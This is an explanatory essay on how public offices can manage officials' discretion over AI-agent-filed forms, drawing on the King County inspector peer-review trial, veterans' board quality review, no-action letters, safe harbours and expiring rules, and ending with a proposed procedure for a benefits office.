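These figures are invented, but they show why judgement suits early and varied cases better than a rule does. When agents are new, an office sees few of them, they differ from one another, and a new version may arrive before the rule breaks even. An agency that had to rewrite the rule every year would need 25,000 decisions a year to break even.

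Kaplow separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A rule can be crude and cheap to prepare. If a one-page rule cost $5,000 and saved $20 per decision, it would pay for itself after 250 decisions. But a crude rule may be wrong more often, as when Southwest's ban on human-like robots excludes one with a harmless battery.

Rules can make officials' decisions more or less consistent. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017), a review of research on consistency in government, cites evidence that sentencing rules narrowed the differences between judges. It also cites evidence that needlessly complex rules can widen the differences between frontline officials. This fits Lipsky's account of welfare regulations too long for anyone to apply in full.

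### Davis on confining, structuring and checking

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis proposed three ways to remove unnecessary discretion and control the rest. Confining discretion means setting limits on it, usually with rules. Structuring it means controlling how officials decide within those limits, mainly by making them publish their policies, reasons and precedents. Checking it means having someone else, such as a supervisor or a court, review the decision.

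A benefits office could confine, structure and check its clerks' discretion at the same time. It could confine discretion by forbidding clerks to refuse an application solely because software filled it in. It could structure discretion by requiring clerks to consider whether the resident has seen the final text and to write down their reason. A second clerk could then check some of the files.

Davis also suggested that when agencies do not yet know enough to write a general rule, they could publish a few hypothetical cases and say how they would decide each one. For example, an office might announce that it will accept a form that an agent filled in and the resident signed, but return one that an agent signed on its own, and leave the cases in between open. This takes far less work than writing a full rule and gives clerks examples to reason from.

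In his book, he illustrates his argument with examples but does not test whether these methods work. They can fail when staff keep using the exceptions to a rule, as they did at Boston's housing authority, where the rule confined discretion only on paper. Of these methods, checking has since received the most rigorous test.

### The peer review trial in King County

Food inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, usually work alone. In one restaurant, two of them disagreed about whether a Caesar salad dressing made with raw eggs was a violation. Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, told Stanford Lawyer that restaurant staff often complain that "the last inspector didn't do it like that", which can make inspectors doubt one another. The county was also planning to post ratings in restaurant windows, which would mean little if they depended on which inspector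 came.

Elias worked with Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, on a randomised trial of peer review. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports that they randomly assigned half of the inspection staff to peer review and left the other half to work as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the first group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair took turns leading inspections, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. In weekly meetings, the group went over the parts of the health code that had caused the most disagreement, and the county used these results to write guidance and design training.

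Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that pairs of inspectors who saw identical conditions cited major code items differently in 60 per cent of inspections, even when they agreed about the risks to food. Pairs could differ this often while agreeing about most items. If an inspection covered 20 such items and a pair disagreed about each one only 4.5 per cent of the time, they would still differ on at least one in about 60 per cent of inspections. Small differences in judgement add up when an official has to make many judgements in one case, as an inspector does on a visit or a clerk does with a long form.

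Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17 to 19 per cent more violations. Because no peer was watching during these visits, the inspectors must have carried over what they had learned. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors appeared to shrink.

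The staff had expected arguments. Ho and Elias report that one inspector remembered an earlier attempt at standardisation as "torture". This time inspectors found the visits useful, and one wrote, "I do not feel so alone, which is nice." They also picked up practical tricks, such as asking a deli manager to take the meat slicer apart, which reveals dirt inside a machine that looks clean.

### What the trial leaves uncertain

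More citations are not necessarily more accurate ones. Lenient inspectors had probably been missing real problems, but two inspectors can also become more alike by adopting the same mistake. This risk is greater for clerks dealing with AI agents because they have no text on agents to check their conclusions against, while the inspectors were arguing about a model code of nearly 800 pages.

The trial also combined several measures, any one of which could have produced most of the gain: inspectors watched a colleague, compared scores, attended meetings and received new guidance. Ho and Elias report that substantial differences between inspectors remained. Both designers of the trial wanted peer review to succeed, though random assignment limits how much this could have affected the comparison.

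King County then adopted peer review for all its inspectors, but only monthly or every two months. Nobody has tested whether these much less frequent reviews have the same effect.

Later events in the county show how easily another pressure can work against such a gain. When the county introduced restaurant ratings, it sent separate contract inspectors to observe kitchens without giving the owners a report. Eighteen months into the rollout, Ho and Elias had found no appreciable change in food safety risks or illness, but the county's regular inspectors were citing fewer critical violations. They seem to have become more reluctant to cite violations once a citation could lower a public rating. Publishing how many agent-filed forms each clerk refuses might likewise change what clerks record more than how carefully they decide.

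### Reviews that did not improve decisions

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for former US service members, had a review programme that looked stronger than King County's. Full-time lawyers checked 5 to 10 per cent of judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision was issued. Because the drafts were chosen at random, researchers could compare reviewed cases with unreviewed ones.

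In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals and found that quality review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the decision. They conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The review was meant to correct errors, but it also produced the Board's official accuracy score, so each additional error the review team reported made the Board look worse. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, add that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

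The Board still checks a random sample each month, but GAO found that it had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors. King County's inspectors, by contrast, used their disagreements to decide what to discuss and teach.

Peer review can also fail because staff avoid it. In *A Higher Bar or an Obstacle Course?*, Dissanayake and Ritchie (2022) studied an international development agency that required review for some projects. They found that staff manipulated their projects to avoid review, and found no evidence that reviewed projects kept closer to their budgets or completion dates. In King County, everyone in the peer review group took part, so there was no threshold to stay under. Selecting files at random has the same advantage.

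Ho and Sherman conclude from the wider literature that ongoing methods, such as peer review and monitoring, seem to work better than audits and appeals after the fact. They stress that the evidence is thin and that much of it comes from schools and hospitals. Monitoring often loses its effect over time, especially when local managers lose interest. In one program they describe, headmasters falsified the teacher attendance records they had to keep for a bonus scheme. Outside observers may do better. Ho and Sherman also cite work in India by Banerjee and colleagues, in which decoy observers improved police behavior even when supervisors would not see the results.

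### Published decisions and no-action letters

Peer review helps the officials who take part, but officials elsewhere learn from it only if someone writes down the answer. An agency can publish selected decisions and require later officials either to follow them or to distinguish them by explaining why the new case is different. For example, if a published decision accepts a form because the resident read it before signing, a clerk could distinguish a case in which the resident never saw the form.

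This works best for questions that recur in the same form, such as whether an AI agent counts as an authorised representative. It helps less with questions of fact. The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes precedents that immigration judges must follow, and these can define persecution, but judges must still decide whether to believe each applicant. Even with these precedents, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues still found judges in the same courthouse granting asylum to people from the same country at very different rates.

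Published decisions can also spread an early mistake. If offices see only that the first two counties refused an agent, they may copy the refusal and start an information cascade. Publishing the evidence and reasons reduces this risk because a later clerk can see how little evidence the first decision rested on. As another safeguard, US customs law generally requires the government to publish a proposal and invite comments before revoking a ruling that has been in effect for at least 60 days. Officials can therefore give a quick first answer, and people who have come to rely on it can comment before it changes.

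In a no-action letter, a regulator's staff tell one company that they will not recommend enforcement if it does exactly what it has told them it plans to do. A developer might ask a state agency whether its AI agent may submit residents' applications, and the agency could agree on condition that residents approve the final text. Staff can issue such a letter quickly and tailor it to the company's plan. The regulator can also ask for data in return, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in 2017 when it gave a no-action letter to Upstart, a lender that used machine learning to assess borrowers.

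Other companies read these letters and treat them as law. In 1992 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, told the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel that it could leave a shareholder proposal on discrimination against gay employees off its ballot. Staff said in the letter that they would take the same view of other proposals about employment, and companies could rely on this even though the public had had no say. A federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that the SEC had not needed to consult the public first. The SEC dropped the policy in 1998, after inviting public comment.

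The Cracker Barrel no-action letter shaped what shareholders could vote on for about six years. A letter about AI agents could last as long and favour whoever asked first, most likely a company with lawyers. An agency can reduce both risks by publishing each request, letting others comment within a few weeks, and stating that the letter lapses when the agent changes substantially. No trial has tested whether no-action letters lead to better decisions than the alternatives.

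### Safe harbours and rules that expire

A safe harbour protects an official or firm from liability if they followed stated steps. It should help an official who refuses AI agents out of fear, since she can show that she followed the steps if something goes wrong. Its value depends on what those steps are.

Frakes and Gruber found that hospital spending was about 5 per cent lower for military patients who could not sue. In a passage that Healthcare Dive quotes, they suggest that a safe harbour could have a similar effect if it protected doctors who give the treatment they would choose without the threat of a lawsuit. They warn that the effect is ambiguous if it instead protects the prevailing norm, which already includes defensive habits. Doctors who do more than the norm might cut back, but those who do less might add unnecessary care to gain protection.

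The same could happen with paperwork. Suppose three clerks out of ten ask for no extra documents with an agent's form, five ask for two, and two ask for four. If each clerk handles one form, residents have to find 18 documents. The office then protects any clerk who asks for two, because that is the most common number. If every clerk switches to two, the two strictest clerks relax but the three most lenient become stricter, and residents have to find 20. An office should therefore choose steps by what they prevent, and drop those that prevent nothing.

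The evidence for safe harbours is indirect, because military doctors did not have to follow a checklist to avoid lawsuits from service members. The protection also depends on who grants it. A county manager can promise not to discipline a clerk who follows the checklist but cannot stop a regulator from fining a bank.

An interim rule with an expiry date suits a technology that changes every few months. The office adopts a provisional answer, says when it will end, and renews it only if the evidence supports it. An expiry date makes the one-page rule from Kaplow's example less risky, because a bad answer does not last indefinitely. The Victorian regulator's order to block ChatGPT worked partly this way.

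Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes routine. Successive Italian governments kept extending a temporary liability shield for officials although nobody had published an estimate of its effects. A useful rule can also lapse because everyone was too busy to review it, and clerks go back to guessing. An office can guard against both problems by deciding in advance what evidence it needs, who will collect it, and what clerks should do the day after the rule expires.

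### A procedure for one office

A benefits office that receives 400 agent-filed forms a month could combine several of these tools without waiting for a national rule.

An office would first log each decision about an agent, with a one-sentence reason. The entry should record what the agent did, how the clerk knew, and which product it was, if the resident can say. Refusals need their own code, since an entry marked only "incomplete" doesn't show that the clerk made a decision about an agent. The office could also ask on its form what help the applicant had, but residents will answer honestly only if they are confident that having had help will not count against them.

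Clerks would then send new kinds of cases to one named person, who has to answer within two working days. The clerk should record the filing date at once, so that the resident does not lose benefits because of the wait. The office must also set a default answer for when the deadline passes, or clerks could be left waiting as they are when nobody answers an email. For an ordinary application, the default could be to process the form like any other, provided it meets the usual legal requirements.

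Each month, a second clerk would review a random sample of both refusals and admissions without seeing the first clerk's decisions, because a reviewer who knows the decision may simply follow it. Reviewing only admissions would leave the office unable to learn from its wrongful refusals, which seldom come to light on their own. Wrongful refusals can be common in benefits work even without AI agents. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that US agencies handled nearly half of food-assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. They argue that agencies have a legal duty to evaluate both human and automated decisions, because otherwise nobody can tell which are more likely to wrongly deny someone benefits.

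The office should sample refusals and admissions separately. If clerks refuse 100 of the 400 forms, a random 5 per cent of all forms would include only about five refusals. If one refusal in ten is wrong, a sample of five has a 41 per cent chance of containing a mistake, while a sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance. Twenty refusals and 20 admissions would be a reasonable start. Clerks who disagree should meet to discuss why, as the inspectors did, and the office should not use the results to score anyone's performance. If possible, the office should review the sampled refusals before sending them out, since correcting a draft is easier for everyone than an appeal.

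The named person would publish the answers with their reasons, after removing anything that could identify a resident. Each answer would expire after a set period, perhaps six months. Before renewing it, the manager would look at how many cases it had covered, how often reviewers had disagreed with it, and whether the agents had changed.

| Step | Tested or inferred | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
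| Log each decision with a reason | Inferred | Davis's argument for open reasons |
| Send new cases to a named person, with a deadline | Inferred | Most Italian procurement officers asked for an opinion when they could, but this does not show that asking improved decisions |
| Review a random sample of refusals and admissions | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results | Peer review made King County's inspectors more consistent, while review at the veterans' board had no appreciable effect |
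| Publish the answers | Inferred | Immigration precedents coexist with large differences between judges |
| Set an expiry date | Inferred | Italy's repeated extensions show how it can fail |

Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, or any part of it on decisions about AI agents. A state with many counties could test it as King County did, by randomly choosing half of its offices to start first and comparing them with the others.

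Other workplaces would have to adapt it. A cabin crew cannot wait two days, so the named person would have to be someone at head office they can call before departure. A bank cannot publish exactly which payments it stops without helping criminals or revealing which customers it has reported. It could still share anonymised cases among its compliance officers and have two of them assess the same alert separately.

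### Cost, delay and blame

These measures take time that an overloaded office may not have. Suppose a log entry takes one minute, 20 new cases a month take the named person half an hour each, and a second reading of 40 files takes 15 minutes each. For about 400 agent-filed forms a month, the total is about 27 hours, or four minutes per form. That is a real burden for a small team, though some of it replaces time clerks already spend asking colleagues what to do. An office with ten such forms a month would do better to share a named person and a set of published answers with its neighbours. King County's version took more time. If a pair of inspectors covered as many restaurants in a day as one would have alone, the weekly visits reduced the group's inspections by about a tenth.

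AI could reduce some of this work. Goldsmith and Yang propose tools that find the relevant passage in a long regulation and help supervisors see whether staff treat similar people similarly. Such a tool could search the log for pairs of cases that look alike but had different outcomes. Goldsmith and Yang do not report a trial of these tools, and an office would still have to check the matches.

Slower service is a more serious objection, because a careful answer that arrives after the rent is due may be of little use. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* documents years of uneven progress at three US federal agencies as they tried to balance the quantity of decisions against their quality. The procedure limits the delay by holding up only new kinds of cases and a small sample of refusals. It would still slow the office down if clerks began calling every case new to avoid deciding. This would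 show up in the log, and the named person could send familiar cases back.

Managers could also use the log to assign blame. If a clerk admits an agent that later does harm, her name and reason will be on file, while the harm from a colleague's wrongful refusal may never be noticed. The clerk in the earlier example was already safer refusing, and she would have even more reason to refuse if managers consulted the log only after an accident. Reviewing refusals offsets this, because a clerk who refuses every agent will also have to explain herself.

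Ideally, the log would have little to do with punishment. Ho and Elias describe an Oakland police programme of the late 1960s and early 1970s that let officers with many complaints or violent incidents discuss their cases with senior colleagues instead of facing formal disciplinary review. Aggressive incidents appeared to fall among those who took part, but the officers had chosen to join, and budget cuts ended the programme before anyone could learn much from it. A longer-lasting example comes from American aviation, where pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA.

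A benefits office could similarly promise not to discipline a clerk for an honest decision that she logged with a reason, and reserve discipline for concealment and bad faith. But a court or a journalist with a records request may still obtain the log, and clerks who know this may write reasons so bland that nobody can learn from them. Managers can check for this by reading a few entries and asking whether a new colleague could use them to decide the next case.
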